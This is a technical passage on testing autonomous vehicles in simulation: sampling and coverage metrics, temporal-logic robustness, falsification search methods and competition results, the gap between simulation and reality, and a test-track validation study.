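A Halton sequence places each new point in a gap between earlier ones. For the first parameter, it repeatedly halves the range, so the trigger distances would begin 15, 12.5, 17.5, 11.25, 16.25, 13.75 and 18.75 m. The first ten values leave only two of the ten intervals empty. The second parameter uses thirds, the third uses fifths, and each further parameter uses the next prime number, so that the parameters do not rise and fall together. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* page lists random and Halton sampling as its two passive methods, alongside three that learn from earlier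 runs. When a Scenic program leaves a parameter to VerifAI, Scenic uses the Halton method by default. But Scenic draws a new point after every rejection, so each rejected scene leaves a hole in the pattern.

Halton sequences also get worse as the number of parameters grows. With 32 parameters, the last two would use the primes 127 and 131. Over the first 126 tests, both parameters would rise steadily from near zero, so a low value of one would always come with a low value of the other.

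A grid tests every combination of a few chosen values for each parameter, so n parameters with m values each require m^n tests. The table assumes five values per parameter and half an hour per run on one machine.

| Parameters | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 12.5 hours |
| 3 | 125 | 2.6 days |
| 6 | 15,625 | 11 months |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 557 years |

Even so, the grid includes only five values of each parameter. If the trigger distances are 10, 12.5, 15, 17.5 and 20 m, and the car fails only between 13 and 14 m, no test will reveal the failure.

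Combinatorial testing gives up on covering every full combination. In t-way testing, every combination of values of any t parameters has to appear in at least one test. Take three parameters with two values each: dry or rain, day or night, straight or bend. There are eight full combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

- dry, day, straight
- dry, night, bend
- rain, day, bend
- rain, night, straight

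The saving grows quickly with more parameters, because a single test with 32 parameters covers 496 pairs, which is why 90 configurations were enough for the steering study. But a car that fails only on a bend in the rain at night would pass all four tests above. Three-way testing would catch this failure, but in this example it requires testing all eight combinations.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 paper, combines these methods. The goal is the smallest test set that has a required minimum number of tests in every cell of the space, tests at both ends of each range where feasible, and every two-way or three-way combination of the influential factors. Finding the smallest set is a hard combinatorial problem, so the paper's method builds a good set step by step.

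Someone still has to decide which factors are influential. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, studied 6,122 simulated lane-keeping tests and found that they could best predict the outcomes by using both the shape of the road and the car's behaviour. Of these, only the shape of the road can help choose new tests, because the car's speed and steering are unknown until the car drives.

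### What a coverage percentage measures

Random sampling can miss whole kinds of road. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of roundabouts, which randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover well. If one route in 500 crosses a roundabout, an engineer must sample 500 routes on average to get one that does. Coverage measures are meant to expose such gaps.

Carmakers often use classification trees, which split each aspect of the input, such as the weather, into classes, or bins. They then build tests by combining these classes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an operational design domain is too complex for tree-like structures and needs something more general.

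Coverage is then the share of the admissible bins that contain at least one test. *WM-Cov* (2026) calculates this share for each dimension, such as the type of interaction, and for selected pairs of dimensions, then combines them:

coverage = α × (weighted average over single dimensions) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

Suppose there are four kinds of weather and two of lighting, and an engineer tests dry day, dry night, rainy day and foggy day. The tests cover 75 percent of the weather bins, 100 percent of the lighting bins and 50 percent of the pairs. With equal weights, the total for these same tests is 69 percent if α is 0.5 and 80 percent if α is 0.8.

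The size of the bins matters even more. Two parking tests, with trigger distances of 14 and 18 m, give full coverage if the bins are 10–15 and 15–20 m, but only 20 percent if the same range is divided into one-metre bins. If the car fails only below 12 m, both tests miss the failure, even though coverage with the wider bins is full. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, also from 2026, cites earlier work that found no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage in either combinatorial testing or methods that group similar inputs.

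A bin counts as covered whether it holds one easy test or a thousand hard ones, even if the car crashed in all of them. Rare and common situations count equally unless someone weights them. Anything without a bin, such as the cyclist missing from the parking scenario, doesn't affect the coverage percentage.

The "ODD Coverage Score" in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates scenario-generating systems rather than sets of tests. It uses six equally weighted criteria, including the types of road a system covers and how much control it gives the user. A system could therefore score 90 out of 100 without having been used to test a car.

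## Checking runs against a specification and searching for failures

After the simulator has run a configuration, a monitor checks whether the system passed. A requirement such as "the vehicle should follow its line" is too vague for a program to check because it sets no distance or time limit. For an experimental system that steers aircraft along a runway, Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) expresses this requirement in metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to words such as "always" and "eventually". Signal temporal logic, the other common choice, does much the same for continuously varying quantities such as speed.

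### From a requirement to a formula

The smallest part of a formula compares a measured quantity with a limit, as in "deviation ≤ 1.5". Larger formulas join such comparisons with "not", "and" and "or", and add operators for time. G stands for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until", and square brackets give an interval in seconds. Boeing's requirement becomes

G (deviation ≤ 1.5)

To get more varied tests, the researchers also let the plane start up to 8 m to the side of the line. Many of these runs would violate the formula at the first instant, so they used a weaker one:

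F[0,10] G (deviation ≤ 1.5)

The plane must be within 1.5 m of the line at some moment in the first 10 seconds and then stay within that distance until the run ends. With the operators reversed, G F[0,10] (deviation ≤ 1.5) would only require the plane to be within 1.5 m of the line at least once every 10 seconds, so a plane that weaved across the runway for the whole run could pass.

A formula can also be correct but incomplete. For example, a car that never moves satisfies "never hit anything". *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. To avoid this gap, it checked for cars that got stuck or did not complete their mission, as well as for collisions.

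### Calculating a robustness value

A monitor calculates the robustness value of a formula from the values of its parts. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules, which in simplified form are:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| quantity ≤ limit | limit − quantity |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
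| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the lowest value of A in the interval |
| eventually A | the highest value of A in the interval |

For a simple "always" requirement, such as staying within a metre of the lane centre, the value is the smallest margin in the run.

Evaluating nested operators takes one more step. Suppose a vehicle must get to within 1.5 m of its line in the first 10 seconds and stay there, and the simulator records its deviation every 5 seconds.

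| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation (m) | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Margin (1.5 − deviation) | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lowest margin from this time on | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last row gives the value of "always within 1.5 m" from each moment onward. "Eventually within 10 seconds" takes the highest of the entries for 0, 5 and 10 seconds, which is +0.2, so the run passes. If the requirement were "always within 1.5 m" from the start, the value would be the first entry, −4.5.

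The reading at 20 seconds alone determines the +0.2. Because the rules keep only a minimum or a maximum, the value does not reflect how long a violation lasts. Under "always within 1.5 m", a vehicle gets −0.5 whether it is 2 m off for an instant or for the whole run.

The monitor can also miss what happens between readings, such as a swerve at 12 seconds in the example. This has affected results in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that search for violations. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, re-ran the entrants' counterexamples and could not confirm some from a tool called FalCAuN, because it ignores some of the behaviour between its observation points.

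### Searching for the lowest value

Let ρ(c) be the robustness value of the run that configuration c produces. Falsification then means searching for the c that minimizes ρ(c), and the search can stop once ρ(c) is negative.

One ARCH-COMP benchmark is a simulated car with an automatic gearbox that starts at rest and must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe each test by ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, at evenly spaced times. With full throttle at the first three throttle times and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, which gives a robustness value of about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, which gives about −0.2. A pass/fail monitor would report the first run only as a pass. The robustness value shows that the run nearly failed, so a search program can try similar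 inputs next.

The program usually cannot rely on gradient descent to minimize ρ, because the minimums and maximums put kinks in the function, the simulator adds further complications, and there may be many local minima. Search programs therefore treat the simulator as a black box that turns a configuration into a number.

Random search does not use these numbers. It draws each configuration independently. If a share p of configurations violate the specification, it needs 1/p runs on average to find one. Dreossi and colleagues tested a neural network that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, varying the starting position and angle as well as the pole's mass and length. The network failed for 38 of 1,000 random settings, or about one in 26. If only one configuration in a thousand fails, 1,500 random runs still have a 22 percent chance of missing every failure (0.999^1500).

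Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose each new test. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to a few initial runs. The model predicts ρ for every untested configuration and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then runs the configuration that looks most promising, adds the result to the model and repeats.

Suppose an engineer has tested the parking scenario with trigger distances of 10, 12 and 20 m and obtained ρ values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. For 13 m, the model predicts 0.35 with an uncertainty of only 0.05, because 12 m has already been tested. For 16 m, it predicts 0.45 with an uncertainty of 0.3. One common rule subtracts twice the uncertainty from the prediction and picks the distance with the lowest result. This gives 0.25 for 13 m and −0.15 for 16 m, so the program tries 16 m next, even though the predicted value there is higher. Choosing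 each test this carefully is worthwhile when a simulation takes half an hour, but the model becomes less reliable as the number of parameters grows or if ρ jumps.

The cross-entropy method adjusts a distribution over configurations instead of picking one point at a time. It draws a batch of configurations, keeps those with the lowest values, fits a new distribution to them and draws the next batch from that. If the first 100 trigger distances are spread evenly over 10–20 m and the ten lowest values all come from distances between 11 and 13 m, most of the second batch will fall in or near that range. After several rounds, most of the configurations drawn should fail or nearly fail. An engineer who suspects where the failures lie can start from a distribution centred there. The final distribution can also generate many more examples of the failure for retraining. However, the method may settle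 on one group of failures and stop drawing from regions that contain others.

Researchers developed adaptive stress testing for aircraft collision-avoidance software. It looks for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one. At every time step, a program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian speeding up or an error in a distance reading, and the simulator advances one step. The program's reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances earn lower rewards. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a large penalty, usually a smaller one the closer the system came to failing. Reinforcement learning or a tree search looks for the sequence of disturbances with the highest total reward.

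Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a crash that needs one sensor error with probability 0.01 scores better than a crash that needs three pedestrian movements with probability 0.1 each, or 0.001 together. The accuracy of the ranking depends on the probabilities that the engineer supplies. *Verification of an Airport Taxiway Path-Finding Algorithm* (He, Du and colleagues) cites work that combined the method with verification tools for neural networks to check vision-based controllers, which are very difficult to verify formally.

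### How VerifAI connects the parts

VerifAI, a toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues, runs any of several search methods in the same loop. A sampler chooses a configuration and sends it over a network connection to the simulator, which runs the system and returns a record of the run. The monitor calculates a score, and VerifAI saves it in a table with the configuration. If the search method uses feedback, VerifAI also sends the score to the sampler. The user can write the specification as a temporal-logic formula, a function to minimise or ordinary code. Because VerifAI and the simulator exchange only configurations and records, VerifAI can work with a new simulator once someone has written the connection, and it can use several simulators at once.

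This arrangement conflicted with the original design of Scenic. A Scenic program defined one fixed distribution, whereas a search method that learns has to change how it draws tests. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues therefore added external parameters, whose values come from an outside sampler. In the parking scenario, two lines at the top of the program hand the trigger distance to VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, which replaces the default, Halton sampling:

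```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
trigger = VerifaiRange(10, 20)
```

The parked car then gets the behaviour `PullOut(trigger)`, which no longer samples its own distance. Scenic first gets the distance from VerifAI, say 13.2 m, and treats it as a constant. It then samples the parking spot, the angle and everything else as usual.

This division lets an engineer search over one or two features and keep realistic variety in the others. It also makes the feedback noisy, since the same value, such as 13.2 m, may lead to a crash at one parking spot and a safe run at another. If the scene breaks a requirement, there is no run to score, so by default Scenic sends the sampler a special value that marks the rejection.

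### Searching with a simplified network first

A full closed-loop run has to render camera images and feed them to the network, and much of this work is wasted if the network's outputs cannot change the outcome. Dreossi and colleagues avoid some of this waste by comparing a perfect classifier with one that is always wrong. They use the term "region of uncertainty" for the configurations that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the wrong one.

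Consider a car driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 8 m/s², each run lasts 10 seconds, and the car must stay more than 5 m from the obstacle. If it detects the obstacle at once, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, so it is safe whenever the obstacle starts more than 30 m away. If it never detects the obstacle, it travels 200 m, so it is safe only if the obstacle starts more than 205 m away. The region of uncertainty at this speed runs from 30 to 205 m. Finding it requires no images, because the imaginary classifiers take none as input.

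The search then needs closed-loop runs only for the pictures in that range that the real network gets wrong. If none of these runs violates the specification, the search revises the region and looks for new mistakes until it finds a counterexample or the computing budget runs out. Dreossi and colleagues do not claim that an unsuccessful search proves the system correct.

The method assumes that the two imaginary classifiers produce the best and worst possible outcomes. This is reasonable for braking before a stationary obstacle, where detecting the obstacle late is no worse than never detecting it. It is less certain for a car that steers around obstacles, since a network whose output changes partway through the maneuver could cause a crash that a consistently wrong one would not.

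### Testing a car detector in good and bad weather

An engineer who already has a condition in mind can skip the search and compare test sets. Fremont and colleagues did this with SqueezeDet, which draws boxes around the cars in an image. They trained it on 4,000 images showing one to four cars at random places on the road, facing within 10 degrees of the road's direction, at any hour of the day.

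The general test set contained 200 new images from the same scenarios. For the other two sets, the researchers fixed the time and weather. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that the network detects.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rainy | 72.8% | 92.8% |

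Recall hardly changed, so the network missed few extra cars on rainy nights. Instead, it drew more boxes that matched no car. The figures imply roughly 16 such boxes per 100 real cars at noon and 35 on a rainy night.

The design cannot separate the effects of darkness and rain, because both changed together. Two more test sets, one of rainy noons and one of dry midnights, would have separated them. The result also does not show how the false boxes would affect a moving car, because the test involves no driving.

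### A car that runs a red light

For a closed-loop test, Fremont and colleagues used one of CARLA's example autonomous driving programs. The program plans and steers but has no perception component, so the experiment demonstrates the search rather than the weaknesses of a learned component.

The test car approaches a junction to turn right. Its light turns green, but a car on the crossing road runs the red light. The crossing car is not entirely reckless, since it slows down to keep a minimum distance from any car in front of it. Three things vary:

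- the distance between the two cars when the light changes, from 10 to 30 m
- the speed of the crossing car, from 5 to 12 m/s
- the junction, drawn at random from the four-way junctions on the map

The specification required the two cars to always stay more than 5 m apart. VerifAI ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, Town05 and Town03, with the same Scenic code. About 21 percent of the runs on Town05 and 17 percent on Town03 violated the specification.

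The distance at which the light changed mattered most, and most violations occurred when it was between 15 and 25 m. (The journal version gives the range of this distance as 10–30 m. The 2020 preprint by Fremont and colleagues gives 10–20 m, which does not fit this result.) The junction also made a large difference. The program did worst where the roads had four lanes and the turning radius was about 6.5 m, because both cars often merged into the same lane at once.

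A violation here means a gap of 5 m or less, so the percentages are not crash rates. The researchers drew distance and speed uniformly, so the percentages estimate how often the program fails in the scenario as written, which failures found by a guided search would not.

### Which search method works best

ARCH-COMP gives the most systematic comparison. Each tool has ten trials to find a violation of each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers count simulations rather than hours because the teams use different computers. Teams entered eight tools in 2026. Khandait and colleagues named no winner because every tool had strengths and weaknesses and some teams attempted only part of the benchmark.

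Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared their tool, LLM-Falsifier, with the previous year's competition results, which Khandait (2025) reports in *ARCH-COMP 2025*. LLM-Falsifier gives a language model the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results of up to ten earlier runs, and asks it for the next test. With GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, it matched or beat the best competition tool on 14 of 21 requirements. The table shows five of the 21, with the average number of simulations in successful trials.

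| Requirement | Best 2025 tool | LLM-Falsifier | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays at or below 120 for 20 s | 4.8 | 1.0 | no success |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 8.7 | no success | 923 (1 trial of 10) |
| Levitating magnet settles near its target | 2.0 | 97 (1 trial of 10) | 38.6 |
| Rule on the gaps in a line of five cars | 31.4 | 17.1 | 28.5 |
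| Steam condenser's pressure stays in range | 45.1 | no success | no success |

The language model needed only one simulation to break the speed limit because full throttle is enough, and the input's name makes that easy to guess. A numerical method works with ten unnamed numbers. The names seem to have helped less with the magnet, where random search easily beat the language model. The researchers stopped LLM-Falsifier after 100 simulations to save money, so it might have found more with the full 1,500. On the other hand, the benchmarks are public and may have been in the model's training data.

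FReaK was the best 2025 tool in 20 of the 21 cases. It fits a simpler model to the system's behaviour and calculates which input would bring that model closest to a violation. FReaK did not enter in 2026, but two new tools did. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to build an input step by step, with a reward based on how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation. It found an input that broke the speed limit in all ten trials, after 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses a language model, found one on its first attempt every time. For the rule about staying in fourth gear, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average, while random search needed 48.

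Most of these benchmarks are control systems with a few inputs and no camera, so the ranking may not carry over to a car with a perception network. The results still support starting with random search. It is sometimes as fast as any other method, it needs no tuning, and the failures it finds can be counted. If it finds nothing, the engineer has good reason to try several guided methods that work in different ways.

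### How a search can mislead

The number that a search program minimises can be a poor guide when a specification mixes units. Another rule for the simulated gearbox says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. To violate this rule, a test has to keep the engine below 3,000 and still get the car up to 35 within the first 4 seconds. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so the rule's value is the larger of two numbers, one in revolutions per minute and the other in units of speed.

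Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 in one run and the car reaches 34. The margins are 400 and 1, so the value is 400. In another run, the engine peaks at 3,390 and the car reaches only 10, giving margins of 390 and 25 and a value of 390. The program will rank the second run as better, although the first came much closer to breaking the speed limit and its engine was hardly any faster. Dividing each margin by a typical value for that quantity reduces the problem. ForeSee, another 2026 entrant, avoids comparing the numbers directly by measuring only some parts of the formula and checking the rest as true or false. It uses a tree search to decide which parts to measure. On this rule, with inputs in the competition's fixed format, it needed 108 simulations on average, compared with 157 for random search.

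Some violations are unavoidable. If a pedestrian steps out 5 m in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the car needs about 14 m to stop even with perfect reactions. Such runs often have the lowest values, so a guided search tends to find them. One remedy is to exclude these cases from the scenario. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues chose the plane's starting positions and angles so that it could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds. Another remedy is to repeat each failure with a perfect component in place of the real one, and set the failure aside if the crash still happens. This needs care, because a bad controller, rather than the laws of physics, may have caused the crash. The red-light experiment counted every gap of 5 m or less, whether or not a better driver could have avoided it.

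A long list of counterexamples may contain only a few different problems. Dreossi and colleagues recommend samplers without feedback for generating varied failures, because those with feedback tend to produce similar ones. Kim and colleagues ran 20,635 tests on Apollo with a search that repeatedly altered the behaviour of other vehicles and kept the most promising versions. They found 520 hazardous runs, which they reduced to 156 distinct cases and then, by manual analysis, to 15 root causes, an average of about 35 runs per cause. A team that compared two versions of the software by counting hazardous runs could therefore mistake one common bug for dozens.

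A search that finds no violation is weak evidence that a system is safe. No tool in the 2026 competition reported a violation for the steam condenser, though several teams did not try. A year earlier, FReaK had found one in each of ten trials, after an average of 45 simulations.

Part-X divides the search space into regions and estimates what share of the space violates the requirement, with 95 percent confidence bounds. The estimate is meant to be informative even when the search finds no violation. On a benchmark in which an F-16 fighter must avoid hitting the ground, Part-X found no crash and gave both bounds as zero. But four other searches in the same report found crashes in every trial, and LLM-Falsifier found one with its first simulation each time. On one of the requirements for the line of cars, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found violations in nine of its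 ten trials.

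## How well simulated failures match the physical world

A search program returns configurations in which the system failed inside a simulator. Whether a real car would also fail in them depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the physical world for the same configuration. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the gap can make test results misleading. The simulator may miss failures that would happen on the road, which creates false confidence. It may also produce false alarms, which lead engineers to waste time on defects the car does not have.

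Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving. About three quarters tried to reduce the gap, often by making scenes or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 took measurements in more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Making scenes look more realistic does not guarantee a better test, because a network may drive differently in two scenes that look alike to a person.

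### What a simulator has to supply

A simulator needs a model of how the vehicle moves, and an error in that model can change the result of a test. In the braking example from the previous section, the car needed 25 m to stop and had to stay more than 5 m from the obstacle. If the real tyres allow braking at only 7 m/s² instead of the simulated 8 m/s², the car needs 28.6 m. With an obstacle 32 m away, the simulated car stops 7 m short and passes, while the real car stops 3.4 m short and fails.

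The other road users in a simulation need to behave believably. If scripted drivers never brake for the test car, the simulation will produce crashes that an attentive person would have prevented, and if they always give way, it will miss crashes that impatient people would cause.

Simulated sensor signals have to resemble real ones in the respects that affect the network's output. A simulated camera image can differ from a real one in texture, lighting and noise. Simulated lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may return fewer points from each object than the real sensor does.

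Timing differences between simulation and the physical world are easy to overlook. Many simulators wait for the driving software to finish each calculation before advancing, so a network that takes a tenth of a second appears to respond instantly. A real car travelling at 20 m/s would move 2 m in that time.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared the effects of some simulation errors by replacing simulated parts with real ones. The tests used a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. In the first set-up, everything was simulated. In the second, the real car drove, but its software received simulated sensor data. The third used the real car's sensor data with virtual objects added, and the fourth was entirely real. Errors in the sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than errors in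 its motion did, and the third set-up came closest to reproducing the real failures. The results may not hold for full-size cars, where speed and weight make tyre grip and braking more important.

### Four ways to simulate perception

| Method | What it requires | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine | 3D models of roads and objects | Any arrangement of objects, with exact labels | Sensor data differs from real data |
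| Reconstruction from recordings | A recording of the place | Images close to the original | Images break down far from the recorded route |
| Generative world model | Very large amounts of video and driving data | Rare events and new routes | Invented details may be wrong |
| Perception error model | A record of a detector's mistakes | Speed | No mistakes of a kind missing from the record |

CARLA and LGSVL, the simulators used in most of the experiments described so far, render scenes the way video games do. The program stores every object's position, so a monitor can read the distance to a pedestrian directly.

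Reconstruction replaces the game's images with views built from real photographs. The preferred method is currently Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of coloured, semi-transparent blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the photographs. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this method against real driving. A neural network steered a Volkswagen Passat along a 450 m residential street in Munich using the camera image, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The researchers rebuilt the street in CARLA and had the same network drive there with two kinds of images.

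| | Runs completed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Real street | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| CARLA with reconstructed images | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| CARLA with its own images | 0 of 3 | 20–23% |

CARLA's own images produced a false alarm in every run, on a street that the network could handle. The reconstructed images removed the false alarm, but the simulated car still drove somewhat differently from the real one. It was outside the corridor that the researchers used for comparison at 67 percent of its recorded positions, by half a metre on average, whereas the real car never left it. Because the real car never failed, the experiment could not show whether the reconstruction would reproduce a real failure. The experiment also covered only one street, and the reconstruction included parked cars but no moving ones.

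A generative world model is a neural network that produces sensor data step by step in response to the car's actions. Waymo (2026) announced one based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Further training enabled it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout and the other road users, and they can change the weather with a written instruction. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

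Waymo says its model stays realistic when the simulated car takes a completely new route, while Gaussian splatting breaks down because the recording lacks the necessary views. Its announcement includes sample videos, but no measurements of how closely the output matches real sensor data or how often the Waymo software behaves the same way with simulated and real data. There may be no real lidar recording to compare with the simulated elephant. The simulations can still expose weaknesses worth investigating, but passing them is weak evidence that a car could handle a real elephant.

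Generated scenes can also be harder to score. If the model does not record exactly where objects are, the monitor has to use the layout the engineer requested or estimate distances from the generated data.

A perception error model skips the sensor data altogether. The simulator already knows the true state of the world, W, and the model adds an error, E, to imitate what the detector would have reported:

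perceived world = W + E

The planning software then responds to the perceived world. E might remove a pedestrian, place a car a metre too far away or label a van as a lorry. Dreossi and colleagues' two imaginary classifiers, one always right and one always wrong, are the simplest examples. A realistic model makes errors depend on an object's distance, size and type, and on whether it is partly hidden.

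Simulated errors also have to follow a realistic pattern over time. Suppose a detector processes ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten frames of a given second would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But if a miss is followed by another miss 90 percent of the time, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9^9, or about 4 percent. Both error models have the same average error rate, but only the second would produce many crashes.

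These models are fast enough for studying rare collisions because they require no rendering. But each model reproduces the errors of one version of a detector, so retraining the detector makes the model out of date. A model fitted to recordings from dry days also provides no information about the detector's errors in rain.

### From simulation to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues took configurations from a Scenic program and ran them with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They replicated part of the site in the LGSVL simulator by driving around it to collect lidar data and photographs, which they turned into a detailed 3D model.

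In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. Three things vary: how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7–15 s), how far they walk before hesitating (4–7 m) and how long they hesitate (1–3 s). The specification was

G (distance > 2.5 m)

The distance is measured from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre and the side is only 0.95 m from it, so a violation in front of the car is usually closer to a collision than one beside it.

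VerifAI ran 1,294 configurations in the simulator, and 2 percent violated the specification. The researchers picked seven to test on the track: two unsafe (F1 and F2), three safe but close to unsafe ones (M1 to M3), and two with only safe neighbours (S1 and S2). They avoided a second group of failures, which had long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

The real car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ running version 3.5 of Apollo. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so the team started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Eight people needed half a day for setup and another half day for about 25 runs.

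The table shows the robustness values, which here are the smallest distance in each run minus 2.5 m.

| Configuration | In simulation | On the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | −0.59 | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 1.55 | 4.70, 5.39 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 2.28 | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 3.35 | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 | 1 of 3 |
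| S1 | 2.95 | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 3.45 | 3.86, 6.50 | 0 of 2 |

F1 and F2, the two configurations that were unsafe in simulation, were also unsafe in five of their eight runs on the track (62.5 percent), and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. The five configurations that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of their 15 track runs (93.3 percent). The paper's introduction describes these percentages as shares of test cases, but they are shares of runs. F1 and F2 each failed at least once on the track, and four of the other five configurations never did.

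With so few runs, the true rates could be very different. The 95 percent confidence interval is 24 to 91 percent for the first figure and 68 to 99.8 percent for the second. These intervals are too narrow because they treat all the runs as independent, but the eight unsafe-case runs came from two similar configurations. S1 and S2 had no unsafe runs in five attempts, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 52 percent.

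The results suggest that the simulator was better than chance at identifying dangerous configurations. If the six unsafe runs had been spread at random over all 23 runs, the probability that five or more would belong to F1 and F2 would have been under 1 percent. This makes simulation useful for choosing track tests. If the track failure rate for randomly chosen configurations had also been 2 percent, the team would have needed about two days of testing to see one unsafe run.

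Using the simulator to rule out danger is much harder. About 1,268 of the 1,294 configurations were safe in simulation. If only 2 percent of them failed on the track, that would be about 25 failures, compared with about 16 from the 26 configurations that were unsafe in simulation, so most real failures would come from configurations the simulator had classified as safe. Fifteen runs, mostly of configurations chosen for being close to failure, are not enough to distinguish a 2 percent failure rate from a 20 percent one.

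A larger margin in simulation did not reliably mean safer physical runs either. M3 had a larger simulated margin than S1, M1 or M2, but it was the only one of the five configurations deemed safe in simulation to produce an unsafe physical run, which was a very near miss.

Fremont and colleagues also replayed the track data to look for the causes of the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. They attributed four other runs to planning software that kept switching between giving way and going first, and one to a wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They did not establish whether the simulated failures had the same causes, so some of the agreement may be coincidental.

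### Measuring the distance between two runs

A simulated run and a real run can both be safe and still be very different. A direct comparison would take the largest distance between the two cars at any one moment, but this exaggerates small delays. If the simulated car sets off half a second late and then drives exactly like the real one at 10 m/s, the two are 5 m apart for most of the journey.

The Skorokhod distance allows for such delays. It first stretches or compresses the timeline of one run to match the other, keeping all events in the same order. For a given adjustment r, which pairs each time t in one run with a time r(t) in the other, there are two errors: the largest time shift and the largest remaining difference in position. The larger of the two counts, and the Skorokhod distance is the smallest value that any adjustment can achieve:

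d(x, y) = min over r of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(r(t)) − y(t)| )

In the example, shifting the timeline by half a second makes the paths coincide, so the distance is at most 0.5. The distance combines time and position in one number. If they are measured in seconds and metres, a distance of 5 means that no adjustment of the timeline can keep the time shift below 5 s and the difference in position below 5 m at the same time.

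Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, proved that a bound on this distance carries temporal-logic properties from one run to the other. If the distance between two runs is less than δ and the first satisfies a formula, the second satisfies a looser version of it. Take the runway requirement from the previous section, that a plane must get within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay there:

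F[0,10] G (deviation ≤ 1.5)

If the simulated plane satisfies this and δ is 0.2, the real plane satisfies

F[0,10.4] G (deviation ≤ 1.7)

The deviation limit grows by δ, and the time limit by 2δ. An engineer who needs the real plane to stay within 1.5 m could therefore require 1.3 m in the simulator.

To apply this to every configuration in a scenario, the engineer needs an upper bound on the distance across all of them. The largest distance found in any number of tests is only a lower bound, since an untested configuration may have a larger one. The differences can also have unexpected causes. Deshmukh and colleagues compared two models that differed only in the numerical method used to solve their equations, and the results differed enough to violate a requirement on how quickly the system should settle.

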